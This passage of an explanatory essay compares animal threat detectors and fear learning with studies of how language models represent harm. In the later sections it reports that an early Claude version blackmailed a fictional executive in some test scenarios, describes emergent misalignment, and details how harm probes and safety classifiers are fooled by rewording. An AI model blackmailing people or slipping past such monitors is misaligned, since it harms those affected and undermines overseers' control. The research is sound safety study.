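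The field recordings fit this explanation. In 28 hunts, the cuttlefish began the display about a metre from the crab on average, and those that approached faster moved their stripes faster. But the laboratory crabs came from England and had probably never met a predator with moving stripes, whereas the cuttlefish's usual prey may have evolved some defence. The experiment also did not measure how many more crabs the display lets a cuttlefish catch.

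The crab fails to detect the cuttlefish because its detector relies on a simple feature, which is easy to disguise. People who attack AI systems exploit the same weakness. A second, independent cue, such as smell, might still reveal the cuttlefish.

### Neophobia as a fallback

An animal with no suitable detector for a threat can still avoid whatever is unfamiliar, a response called neophobia. Grant Brown, Maud Ferrari and colleagues showed in 2013 that neophobia depends on how dangerous an animal's surroundings have been. They repeatedly exposed fish and tadpoles to alarm cues without linking the cues to any particular predator. These animals later responded defensively to new smells, while animals from low-risk conditions did not. Elvidge, Chuard and Brown, who study neophobia in guppies, report that as little as three days of high risk can be enough. Thapa, Salahinejad and colleagues found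 the same effect of high risk on responses to a new odour in *Background predation risk induces anxiety-like behaviour and predator neophobia in zebrafish* (2024).

The smoke detector principle assumes that the probability of danger is known. For unfamiliar things, recent attacks nearby can be used to roughly estimate it. Suppose a fish loses 1 unit of food by avoiding a new smell and would lose the equivalent of 50 in an attack. It should avoid the smell if the chance of danger is above 2%. The fish should therefore keep feeding in a pond where 1 in 200 new smells comes from a predator, but hide in a pond where 1 in 20 does, even though it will lose food unnecessarily 19 times out of 20.

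Neophobia in the wild can depend on habitat as well as danger. In a field experiment with guppies in Trinidad, *Microhabitat conditions drive uncertainty of risk and shape neophobic responses* found that neophobia also varied with water speed and habitat complexity. The researchers had expected this because these conditions affect how much information a fish can gather about its surroundings.

Some evidence suggests that this caution saves lives. Dorfman and colleagues cite an experiment in which captive fish exposed to predator cues early in life survived better after release. They attribute the better survival to neophobia, though the fish may also have benefited from recognising those particular cues.

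General caution can also reduce survival. In one experiment, wood frog tadpoles from high-risk conditions survived better than others against beetle larvae, which ambush their prey, but worse against crayfish and trout, which pursue it. Of the tadpoles exposed to high risk while still in the egg, 15% survived 36 hours with a trout, compared with 38% of those from low-risk conditions. High-risk tadpoles were more active, which may have made them easier for a trout to find.

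## Models of how simple detectors arise and teach learned concepts

Cowbirds that flee every vehicle at the same distance and crabs that miss a striped cuttlefish both rely on simple detectors that natural selection shaped under other conditions. Researchers cannot rerun that selection to see why it produced one detector rather than another, but they can train a small artificial network on the same problem and examine the detector that results. Models can also help with the harder question of how an animal born with only crude detectors could come to fear something it cannot currently sense, such as a spider that someone has just mentioned.

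### Training a network to predict collisions

*Shallow neural networks trained to detect collisions recover features of visual loom-selective neurons* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the task of predicting collisions could explain the fruit fly's LPLC2 neurons, which respond to edges spreading outwards from a centre. It trained a network on the kind of input these neurons receive, without using any recordings from flies.

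The network learned from about 4,000 simulated scenes, each from the viewpoint of a stationary fly. In a *hit*, a ball travels straight at the fly. In a *miss*, it approaches but passes by, and in a *retreat* it moves away. In a *rotation*, 100 objects circle the fly together, as the surroundings appear to do when a fly turns. Half of the scenes were rotations, a quarter were hits, an eighth were misses, and an eighth were retreats. The balls could come from any direction.

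Each unit of the network covers a cone 60° wide, about the same as one LPLC2 neuron. It receives signals about upward, downward, leftward and rightward motion at points 5° apart. A *filter*, a grid of weights, determines whether motion at each point excites or inhibits the unit. The researchers used one filter for all four directions, rotated in 90° steps, and made its two halves mirror images. This left only 56 weights to train.

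The unit adds up the weighted signals and gives no output if the total is negative:

$$r(t) = \max\left(0,\ \sum_{d} W_d \cdot U_d(t) + b\right)$$

Here $U_d(t)$ is the map of motion in direction *d* at time *t*, $W_d$ is the filter for that direction, and *b* is a constant that training also adjusts. The network adds the outputs of all its units and converts the total into a probability of collision, *P*. Training then changes the weights to reduce the penalty

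$$-\left[\,y\ln P + (1-y)\ln(1-P)\,\right]$$

where *y* is 1 for a hit and 0 for anything else. If the network gives a 90% chance of collision, the penalty is 0.11 when the scene is a hit and 2.30 when it is not. The label contains no information about outward motion, only whether the ball was on course to strike the fly.

### Two opposite detectors

The researchers trained the network from 200 random starting points. Roughly 5% to 15% of the runs got stuck with all the weights near zero, and the others produced one of two filters. In the *outward* filter, motion away from the centre of the unit's view excites it and motion towards the centre inhibits it. The fly's neurons are arranged this way. The *inward* filter is roughly the reverse, so motion towards the centre excites it.

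An inward filter seems useless for detecting collisions, because the edges of an approaching ball spread apart. But a ball that approaches from the side enters the unit's view at the rim, and as its image grows, its leading edge moves towards the centre. Outward units respond to balls that arrive within about 30° of the centre of their view, while inward units respond to those that arrive from between 30° and 90° away. If all directions are equally likely, the shares of balls in these two ranges are

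$$\frac{1-\cos 30^\circ}{2} \approx 6.7\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\cos 30^\circ-\cos 90^\circ}{2} \approx 43.3\%$$

A single inward unit can therefore respond to more than six times as many hits as a single outward unit, which helps explain why it did better.

A fly has more than 200 LPLC2 neurons, which together cover its whole field of view. When the network had more than 32 units, both kinds of filter distinguished hits from the other scenes almost perfectly, and the inward filter lost most of its advantage.

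| | Outward filter | Inward filter |
|---|---|---|
| Motion that excites a unit | Away from the centre of its view | Towards the centre of its view |
| One unit alone | Less accurate | More accurate |
| More than 32 units | Almost perfect | Almost perfect |
| Activity during a hit | Strong, in a few units | Weaker, in many units |
| Scenes it rejects better | Misses and retreats | Rotations |
| Matches the fly's neurons | Yes | No |

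Details of the circuit affected which filter appeared. In the simplest network, adding units changed the balance between the two only a little. In a version that processed inhibition separately, as the fly's inhibitory neurons may do, the share of outward filters rose from about half with one unit to almost 90% with 256. Outward filters also became the more accurate kind when the researchers added a rotating background to half of the hits, misses and retreats. That might be part of the reason flies have them, but Zhou and colleagues say it is unclear whether the background made the scenes more like what a real fly sees.

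### What training explains, and what it leaves open

The outward filter matched the fly's in general shape. When the researchers gave a trained unit the same displays that Klapoetke and colleagues had shown to flies, its responses also closely followed those of the real neurons. Inward motion and motion near the edge of its view both suppressed the unit.

The unit also tracked the angular size of an approaching object, although it received only motion signals. Its response peaked before collision, and the time between the two increased linearly with the ratio of the object's size to its speed, as in the locust's giant neuron. The unit could probably track size from motion because an approaching object's image grows faster as it gets larger, and because a larger image has a longer edge, which excites more motion detectors.

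Training a model on a task can therefore reproduce the tuning of a real threat detector without anyone specifying that tuning. However, the researchers had already built much of the fly's design into the model, including the four directions of motion and the width of the view, so training determined only the arrangement of excitation and inhibition within that design. The result also doesn't imply that flies learn to detect looming. The researchers think that genes mainly determine the fly's circuit, and they treat training as a stand-in for millions of years of selection.

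The inward filter also shows that success at a task does not determine the mechanism, since two networks with nearly perfect scores relied on opposite patterns of motion. Even among the outward filters, some from the more complicated version responded strongly to moving stripes or lacked the inhibition near the rim. Similarly, a high score on a test of harm recognition does not show how an AI system achieved it, because the system could have relied on many different properties of the test cases.

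The network also lacks the unequal losses behind the smoke detector principle. Its training penalty is the same for a false alarm as for an equally confident miss, whereas a fly loses far more by ignoring a real collision than by jumping needlessly. Hits made up one in four of the network's training examples but are much rarer in a fly's life. Zhou and colleagues note that both the penalty and the share of hits affect the filter that training finds. Designers therefore shape a network's detector through the training data and penalty they choose, while an animal's detector reflects the losses and frequencies that its ancestors faced.

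### From a fly's filter to human emotion

People have no LPLC2 neurons, but the trained filter can process any video. Thieu, Ayzenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Visual looming is a primitive for human emotion*, applied it to films and compared its output with people's brain activity, blinking and feelings.

The first test used brain scans of 15 adults who had watched expanding rings, contracting rings and rotating wedges. The network's output predicted activity in the superior colliculus during the expanding rings. The correlation was only 0.12, but about as high as the noise in the recordings allowed. In a second test, infants watched pictures that appeared to rush towards them. About 90% of the time, the network's estimate of collision was higher for a frame that made many infants blink than for another frame. Simple formulas based on the size and growth of the image also predicted the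 blinking well, so this result does not depend on the details of the fly's circuit.

The link with emotion was much weaker. Thieu and colleagues used the network's output to guess which of 20 emotions people had most often reported for a short video clip. The guesses were right for 16.9% of clips, compared with 13.0% by chance. How similar the emotions were in these guesses correlated with how *arousing*, or stirring, they were (0.17), but the correlations with fear (0.11) and pleasantness (0.05) were not statistically significant. The figures for arousal and fear are too close to show that looming affects one more than the other, but they give little support to the idea that looming alone produces fear.

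The type of object approaching also seems to matter. Thieu and Kragel scanned 37 adults for *The human superior colliculus encodes looming- and object-related visual threat* (2025) while they watched clips of dogs, cats, frogs, spiders and dishes of food, some of which came towards the camera. The collision network and a second network trained to recognise objects each helped to predict activity in the superior colliculus, and the object network contributed more. The activity predicted by each network was related to how much fear people reported. *Human superior colliculus pathways represent the form and motion of looming objects* reports similar results from two experiments, in which a network trained to find eye-catching parts of an image also helped to predict activity.

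Thieu and Kragel suggest that the information about objects may reach the colliculus from the cortex. If so, a structure that contains innate detectors also receives information that depends on learning. The brain must then have a way to connect concepts learned in the cortex with much older defensive circuits.

### How a crude detector could teach a concept

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, divides the brain into two systems. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts life with more or less random connections and builds its concepts from experience. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, carries out calculations that genes largely fix.

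The steering subsystem needs its own senses because it has to react before the cortex has learned what anything looks like. Adam Marblestone, who has argued since 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals, describes the superior colliculus in *Asterisk* as the steering subsystem's separate visual system. Byrnes supposes that the superior colliculus, or a neighbouring structure, contains a circuit that responds to small skittering shapes. This crude "spider detector" would also respond to centipedes and harmless spiders, and would miss an odd-looking venomous spider that kept still.

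Such a detector can't explain why a person also becomes nervous on hearing that there is a spider behind them. The concept "spider" is a pattern of activity that the cortex has learned, and the steering subsystem has no built-in way to identify it. In Byrnes's theory, a *thought assessor* connects the two. This circuit receives the concepts currently active in the cortex and learns to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. There may be hundreds or thousands of thought assessors, each predicting a different reaction, such as goosebumps, crying or fleeing from a predator.

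Suppose that someone sees a spider run across the floor for the first time. The detector triggers a reaction, so the person's heart speeds up. The same reaction turns their eyes and attention to the spider, which makes the concept of it active in the cortex. The assessor predicted no reaction, so its prediction was wrong, and the error strengthens its connections from whatever concepts are active at that moment. A simple learning rule for this, which is not specific to Byrnes's theory, is

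$$p = \sum_i w_i x_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta w_i = \eta\,(s-p)\,x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if concept *i* is active and 0 if it is not, $w_i$ is the strength of its connection, *p* is the predicted reaction, *s* is the actual reaction and *η* is the rate of learning. In the following example, *η* is 0.2, and the person happens to see the first spider on an exercise bike:

| Encounter | Predicted reaction | Actual reaction | "Spider" weight afterwards | "Exercise bike" weight afterwards |
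|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider on an exercise bike | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Spider in a bath | 0.20 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Spider in a shed | 0.36 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Spider in a tent | 0.49 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Spider on a woodpile | 0.59 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Exercise bike without a spider | 0.20 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.16 |

Now a friend tells the person that a spider is behind them. The innate detector has nothing to respond to, but the sentence activates the concept "spider", and the assessor predicts a reaction of 0.67. The steering subsystem responds to this prediction much as it would to a signal from its own detector, and the person's heart speeds up. The predicted reaction is weaker than the original one, which fits Byrnes's observation that expecting a spider is usually less unpleasant than meeting one.

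The same mechanism can respond to dangers that the detector misses. Once a person recognises a motionless spider, the concept of a spider is active and the assessor can trigger fear. In Byrnes's theory, an innate reaction can teach people which category to fear, as electric shocks did in the experiments on fear of categories, but without anyone being hurt.

Someone who is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears should not become afraid of Taylor Swift. Byrnes proposes that the spider first pushes the daydream out of the person's mind, and that the assessor learns only while the person is attending to what they see. While the person is imagining something, the assessor still makes predictions but does not learn. Otherwise, each harmless thought about a spider would count as evidence that spiders are safe.

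### A model that learned to recognise hands

A computer model shows that a crude detector can teach a complex concept, at least in vision. In *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) wanted to explain how infants learn to recognise hands so early. Hands are hard to learn from images alone because they change shape constantly and rarely stand out.

The researchers gave their program a detector for *mover events*, in which a moving patch of the image touches a stationary patch and makes it move or change. The detector has no information about what hands look like, but hands move things so often that about 65% of the patches it picked out in ordinary videos contained one. Three alternative methods, including one that looked for eye-catching regions, each picked out patches of which less than 2% contained hands.

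The program used the patches as examples to train a classifier. At first, 97% of the patches the classifier labelled as hands were correct, but it found only 2% of the hands in the videos, mostly ones grasping something. The program then found more hands by following each detected hand for up to two seconds to collect other views of it, and by learning where hands usually are in relation to the face and arms. After three rounds, the classifier performed nearly as well as one trained on examples that people had labelled.

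The program also used the mover detector to learn to judge where people were looking. People usually look at an object as they reach for it, so each mover event paired a face with the direction of its gaze. The program then estimated gaze direction in new faces nearly as accurately as adults did.

About a third of the original examples were wrong, yet the first classifier was rarely wrong about what it labelled. This is probably because the hands shared visual features, while the mistakes had little in common. A spider detector that also responds to centipedes and drifting leaves could likewise teach a fairly accurate concept of spiders. But the program learned about hands and gaze, not dangers, and it also relied on a ready-made face detector. Ullman and colleagues leave open whether infants' sensitivity to mover events is innate or learned very early. Their model is stronger evidence for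 the general method than for Byrnes's account of fear.

### Can genes specify a fear of an idea?

Byrnes's theory is indirect because genes may have no direct way to attach a reaction to a learned concept. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, makes this argument in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). He compares the genome to an engineer who wants an AI system to value trees. The trained system will represent trees somehow, but the engineer can't know in advance which of its internal numbers will do so, so they can't write a program that reads them.

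Turner thinks genes face the same obstacle. If the cortex starts with random connections, the neurons that will one day represent "death" have no predictable location. Even the broad area that processes language varies from person to person. Genes therefore cannot wire thoughts of death directly to fear, but they can connect a looming detector to the retina, because the retina's cells are always in the same place.

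A possible answer is that all brains learn similar concepts in a similar order, so a concept such as that of a person ends up in a predictable position relative to simpler visual concepts. Turner replies that the brains of people born blind develop very differently. A circuit that relied on the concept's usual position would fail in these people, yet they care about others too.

This makes such a circuit unlikely but does not rule out every other kind. Turner's personal judgment was at first that there was a 4% chance that genes have access to several interesting kinds of thought. He raised this to 8% after a discussion with another researcher, then lowered it to 3%, partly because of Lehrman's criticism of Lorenz. Lehrman had pointed out that a chick's "innate" pecking develops from movements it makes inside the egg.

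In a comment on Turner's essay, one critic argues that evolution had already solved the problem of how genes gain access to abstract concepts. Circuits that control the body's reactions existed before the cortex did, and the cortex learns partly by predicting the bodily signals they produce. Thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon therefore activates the old circuits, although no gene specifies where that thought is located. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this but asked for evidence that genes gain access to abstract concepts this way.

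Turner's argument is about direct wiring, whereas the comment and Byrnes both describe an indirect route, so the two sides are closer than they appear. Genes do not need to specify where a concept is if they can provide examples of it, which an innate detector does each time it responds.

However, this route works only for concepts that regularly accompany a reaction the steering subsystem already has. "Spider" is such a concept if people have a spider detector. Carbon monoxide has no smell or visible sign, so a fear of it would have to come through other concepts already linked to such a reaction, such as suffocation. The more abstract the danger, the more the fear depends on learning rather than on the original detector.

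### When the wrong concept is active

An assessor strengthens its connections from every active concept, including some that have nothing to do with the danger. In the discussion of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, someone asked Byrnes to imagine two people exploring a dark basement when a spider lands on one of them. The other person may become more afraid of spiders, and perhaps of dark corners, but not of their companion. Similarly, a spider on an exercise bike wouldn't make most people afraid of exercise bikes.

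Byrnes first argued that few other concepts stay active when a person attends to something. He then conceded that a spider on a bike also draws attention to the bike, which would become slightly frightening. He expects this fear to usually be too weak to notice, because it would be divided among the particular bike, basement and lighting. It should also fade as the person sees other bikes without spiders.

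The table above illustrates this reply. After five spiders in five places, the weight for "spider" is more than three times that for "exercise bike". One harmless bike lowers the weight for "exercise bike" from 0.20 to 0.16, and four more would lower it to 0.07. But if all five spiders had been on bikes, the two concepts would have ended with equal weights.

Animals sometimes learn the wrong thing, like the song sparrow that gave alarm calls at an empty piano. Ullman and colleagues predict a similar error in infants, who would come to treat a mechanical device somewhat like a hand if they often saw it moving objects. A theory that allowed no such mistakes would therefore be less realistic.

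Garcia and Koelling's finding that rats linked illness with taste, and shock with light and noise, is a more serious problem for the simple rule. All three cues were present each time a rat drank, so the rule would have increased all the weights equally. Attention can't easily explain the difference either, because the rats couldn't know while drinking which punishment would follow.

The theory could explain this if different assessors received different inputs, with the illness assessor receiving mainly tastes. Marblestone suggests that different parts of the learning subsystem may learn from different steering signals. But this adds an inherited restriction on what an animal can learn, which is what Seligman meant by preparedness. Assessors alone do not explain why some fears are easier to learn than others.

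### Harm to other people

A spider detector protects only the person who has it, but recognising harm in general includes recognising harm to others. Byrnes has extended the theory to cover this, though he describes the extension as more speculative. Using pleasure as his example, he suggests that people first learn from their own experience that pleasure goes with smiling, while an assessor learns to link the concept of pleasure with the steering subsystem's pleasure signal.

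When a person then sees someone else, innate detectors for faces and voices briefly turn attention away from the person's own bodily feelings. The concept of pleasure can then respond to something else, such as the other person's smile. This concept weakly activates the assessor, and the steering subsystem treats the resulting signal as information about the other person. Learning is switched off at that moment, so the assessor does not unlearn the link when the first person feels no pleasure of their own afterward. The same steps could apply to pain and a grimace.

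In the same discussion, a reader doubted that the thought "she's happy" has enough in common with actually feeling happy for this to work. Byrnes replied that the two only need to overlap, as "I am juggling" and "you are juggling" do. The reader also suggested that people might have innate detectors for other people's expressions. Byrnes thinks these are unlikely to be the main explanation, because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions.

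### How much evidence there is

Byrnes calls the division between innate detectors and assessors "rock-solid in my mind", but he is less sure about the role of attention and least sure about particular social instincts. Marblestone is more cautious, describing the theory as "far from validated in its details".

Marblestone cites several findings that fit the theory. A 2023 paper in *Nature* reported that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where the theory places most of the inherited detail. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to separate compartments of a learning centre, as a set of assessors would require. In songbirds, dopamine neurons signal how closely each note matches a song the bird has memorised, so learned information can help produce a training signal. These findings make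 the theory more plausible, but other theories could explain them too.

The looming experiments test the theory more specifically. Han and colleagues' mice learned to fear a tone they had heard only with looming discs, so an innate reaction can teach a new fear without pain. Disabling certain brainstem neurons prevented this learning but not the freezing, as the theory predicts if the steering subsystem sends separate signals to the muscles and the learning circuits. However, the experiment tested only a simple cue and nothing like a concept.

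Other results fit less well. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the superior colliculus could not make mice freeze without the amygdala, which Byrnes places in the learning subsystem. An innate response should not depend on that subsystem. But parts of the amygdala might have innate connections, and mice can also defend themselves through a different pathway. Cook and Mineka's laboratory-reared monkeys did not fear toy snakes until they had watched another monkey panic. If monkeys have an innate snake detector that triggers fear, it must require something the toys lacked, such as movement. Alternatively, the detector may only draw attention to snakes, so that monkeys have to learn the fear.

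Marblestone expects a thorough test to require new large-scale brain maps and several years of work. He also points out that developers do not train language models this way. No innate system of simple detectors supervises the models' learning, and their knowledge is fixed once training ends. Byrnes expects AI developers to eventually adopt a more brain-like design, with a separate steering system. Marblestone says that if they do not, we can learn little about AI safety from the theory.

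## Measurements of harm recognition inside language models

Language models have no innate threat detectors to learn from, so any general ability to recognise harm must come from their training. Researchers can look for this ability more directly than in animals, because they can read and change all of a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). Some experiments suggest that models represent harm as an abstract feature. Others suggest that researchers sometimes mistake a style of wording for harm.

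### Extracting a direction and adding it back

Measurements usually start with a harmfulness direction, $\hat{v}$, which is the difference between a model's average activations for harmful prompts and for harmless ones. A new prompt with activations $h$ gets the score $\hat{v}\cdot h$, which measures how far the activations lie along that direction.

High scores for harmful prompts establish only a correlation. The direction might track something that has no effect on the model's behaviour. To test causation, researchers *steer* the model, which means adding the direction to its activations while it processes some other prompt:

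$$h' = h + \alpha\hat{v}$$

*α* sets the strength of the change. If the model now treats a harmless request as harmful, the direction can affect its behaviour. Like stimulating a mouse's neurons with light, steering shows that activity along a direction is enough to produce a behaviour, but not that the model normally needs that activity to produce it.

### Fear and the size of a dose

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters who felt that emotion. To get an *emotion vector* for each word, they averaged the activations for its stories, subtracted the average across all the emotions, and removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text.

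*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of its own research, describes a test of whether a vector for "afraid" responds only to words such as "terror". The researchers gave the model sentences that differed in a single number. In one, a user reports having just taken some number of milligrams of Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain. The researchers measured the activations immediately before the model's reply. According to the summary, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose to dangerous levels, and the "calm" vector became less active.

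The vector's response depends on what the number means in the sentence, which makes it more abstract than a looming detector. A filter for alarming words would treat all these sentences alike, and a filter for large numbers would not distinguish a dangerous number of milligrams of Tylenol from the same number of steps walked. But this was not a test of an unfamiliar harm, because medical writing often discusses Tylenol overdoses and the model had probably encountered this danger many times in training.

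Steering confirmed that some emotion vectors affect what the model does. The model chose between pairs of activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people, and the researchers used its choices to give each activity a score like a chess rating. Adding the "hostile" vector while the model read about an activity lowered that activity's score by 303 points on average, and adding the "blissful" vector raised it by 212.

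In another test, an early version of the model blackmailed a fictional executive in 22% of scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector made blackmail more common. Reducing the "nervous" vector did too, which suggests that something like nervousness normally holds the model back. The dose test didn't alter any vectors, so it does not show whether the "afraid" vector changes the advice the user receives. Anthropic stresses that none of these results shows that the model feels anything.

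### Separating harmfulness from refusal

A difference between average activations can mix harmfulness with refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by studying harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn.

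| Where they recorded | Accepted harmful requests resembled | Refused harmless requests resembled | What the activations reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the instruction | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests | Harmfulness |
| End of the whole prompt | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests | Refusal |

The two places gave different directions. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the directions was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

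Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show that the directions had different meanings. The researchers therefore asked the models whether a request could cause harm, and told them to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. The examples in Zhao and colleagues' conference slides show the pattern:

| Request | Without steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
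|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | Added: "Certainly" | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | Subtracted: "No" | "No" |

The cake example provides little evidence about the refusal direction, because the answer would also have stayed at "No" if the direction had no effect. The bomb example is more informative, because the refusal direction pushed the model towards "No" even though "No" meant that the request was harmless. The harmfulness direction, by contrast, changed the model's answer about harm in the expected way in both examples.

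A reader commenting online on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a summary of the research, objected that answering "No" is different from refusing to answer. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may only produce words that usually express refusal, without representing a decision to decline. This weakens their account of refusal but not the evidence about harmfulness.

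The same method can show that a model recognizes harm even when it doesn't avoid it. When the models accepted certain harmful requests, their activations at the end of the instruction still resembled those for other harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from these activations. It identified 75% of one group of harmful requests that a model called Qwen2 had not refused. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful content, identified 17.8% of them.

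### Parameters shared across kinds of harm

Another way to look for an abstract representation is to damage a model's handling of one kind of harm and see whether others suffer. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, did this by removing *parameters*, the stored numbers that training adjusts. They began with harmful responses and calculated a loss *L* for each, which is larger when the model is less likely to produce that response. For each parameter *W*, they estimated how much the loss would change if they set the parameter to zero:

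$$\Delta L \approx -W\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

A large positive value means that the parameter helps the model produce the harmful response. The researchers selected the parameters with the largest values, excluded any that were also important for ordinary tasks, and set the rest of that group to zero. This removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion.

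The altered models produced far less harmful output, even when the researchers had also disabled their refusals. Their general abilities were largely unchanged, although they followed instructions less well. Removing a similar number of randomly chosen parameters did not have the same effect, nor did removing the next ones in the ranking.

The effect also carried over between kinds of harm. Parameters selected using only requests for malware reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The researchers excluded requests that belonged to both categories they were comparing, so overlapping examples cannot explain this.

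The altered models could still identify harmful requests and explain their dangers, although they sometimes refused to do so until the researchers suppressed the refusals. The parameters needed for detecting harm were largely different from those needed for producing it.

Orgad and colleagues point out that they have shown these parameters to be necessary for harmful output, but not sufficient. A model that kept only them would not work at all. The experiment is also only indirect evidence that models recognise harm abstractly, because the shared parameters are those for *producing* harm. It shows that training has grouped different harms together somewhere in the model, but not that the model recognises them through one feature.

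The grouping may reflect what developers taught the models to refuse more than it reflects harm itself. It was much clearer in models with safety training. In successive versions of the open model OLMo 3, it emerged gradually and strengthened when the developers trained the model to prefer acceptable answers to unacceptable ones. The altered models also refused harmless questions about finance more often, a subject close to some they had learned to refuse.

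A model trained further on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can start to behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Orgad and colleagues reduced this effect by removing a small set of parameters before the extra training. Parameters selected for one subject, such as medical advice, often also worked when the training was on another, such as risky investments. Removing the parameters for harmful responses did not reduce it, so harmful responses and emergent misalignment seem to have different mechanisms. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reports that probes for harmful behaviour, fitted to one misaligned model and applied to another, performed better than chance in all 30 pairings.

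### One direction or many?

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) fitted a separate probe to find a model's internal direction for each of 55 kinds of harm, from racial hate to employment scams. The directions differed, which suggests that the model did not represent harm as a single feature, but they all lay in a space with very few dimensions. Steering the model along the main dimension nearly eliminated harmful output with little loss of usefulness.

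*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) splits each direction into a general part and a specific part. If $\hat{g}$ is the direction for harm in general and $v_c$ is the direction for category *c*, then

$$v_c = (v_c\cdot\hat{g})\,\hat{g} + r_c$$

The remainder $r_c$ is at right angles to the general harm direction and contains only what is specific to the category. In tests on three models and 11 categories, adding it usually increased activity along the general harm direction in later layers. The models seem to connect particular harms with harm in general as they process a prompt, somewhat as a person's fear of one animal can spread to all animals of that kind.

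OLMo 3 7B, the model's seven-billion-parameter version, has a similar mix of shared and separate directions. Its directions for violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drugs lie fairly close together, while the one for privacy violations lies further away. The directions never merge into one during training.

The early stages of that training also show that a harmfulness direction can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones without representing harm. A common measure of a probe is its *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The directions reached about 0.9 or higher near the very start of training, when the network's parameters were still essentially random. Such a network cannot represent harm, so the directions must have relied on words that differed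 between the two sets of prompts. Rewording the test prompts lowered the early figures to between about 0.6 and 0.8.

A strong signal along one direction is hard to interpret by itself. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports directions extracted by two methods. The directions differed, but each still separated harmful from harmless prompts well (AUROC 0.91 to 0.99) when applied to activations collected for the other method. After one of these directions was removed, a new probe fitted to what remained had an average AUROC of only 0.60. Most of the signal available to a probe was therefore in the removed direction, but this does not establish that the direction represented harmfulness.

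### From "bomb" to "bread"

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence that probes can respond to wording rather than harm, in *False Sense of Security*. They fitted probes using harmful prompts from one collection and harmless prompts from another. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections, but their accuracy often collapsed on other collections. A probe for Gemma 3 27B fell from 99.4% to 1.2% on one set of harmful prompts and to 0% on another, labelling nearly all of them harmless. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on the original collections.

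To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers used another language model to replace the harmful content of each prompt and keep its grammar and length the same. "How to make a bomb", for example, became "How to make a bread". They then reworded the harmless versions so that they no longer had the form of the original prompts. The results for Llama 3.1 8B and one collection were typical:

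| Test prompts | Correct label | Probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original, such as "How to make a bomb" | Harmful | 99.5% |
| Harmful content replaced, such as "How to make a bread" | Harmless | 20.6% |
| Harmful content replaced and sentence reworded | Harmless | 96.0% |

The probe flagged almost 80% of the harmless prompts that kept the original form, but only 4% after the rewording. The two versions were equally harmless, so the probe must have relied heavily on sentence structure. Probes also relied on vocabulary, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words.

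A simplified model with two activations shows how this can happen. The first is 3 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. The second is 4 if the request begins with "How to" and 0 otherwise. If every harmful request in the training set begins with "How to" and no harmless one does, the averages are (3, 4) and (0, 0), so the direction between them is (0.6, 0.8). The average scores along this direction are 5 and 0, so a cut-off halfway between them would be 2.5.

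| Prompt | Activations | Score | Probe's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, begins with "How to" | (3, 4) | 5.0 | Harmful |
| Harmless, another form | (0, 0) | 0 | Harmless |
| Harmless, begins with "How to" | (0, 4) | 3.2 | Harmful (wrong) |
| Harmful, another form | (3, 0) | 1.8 | Harmless (wrong) |

This probe makes both mistakes that Wang and colleagues found, flagging the bread and missing harmful requests with a different form. Yet the first activation perfectly separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The experiments therefore show convincingly that these probes relied on superficial patterns, but they cannot show that the models lacked a better signal of harmfulness.

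### The wrong feature or the wrong threshold?

A probe can fail on new prompts because it measures the wrong property, or because it measures a useful property but its cut-off is in the wrong place. Accuracy cannot distinguish these two failures. If every prompt in a new collection scores somewhat lower than the training prompts did, a probe might label all the harmful ones harmless and still rank them above the harmless ones. AUROC would remain high because it depends only on the ranking. The probe in the two-activation example measures the wrong property. It scores the harmless request that begins with "How to" above the harmful one with another form, so no cut-off could label both correctly.

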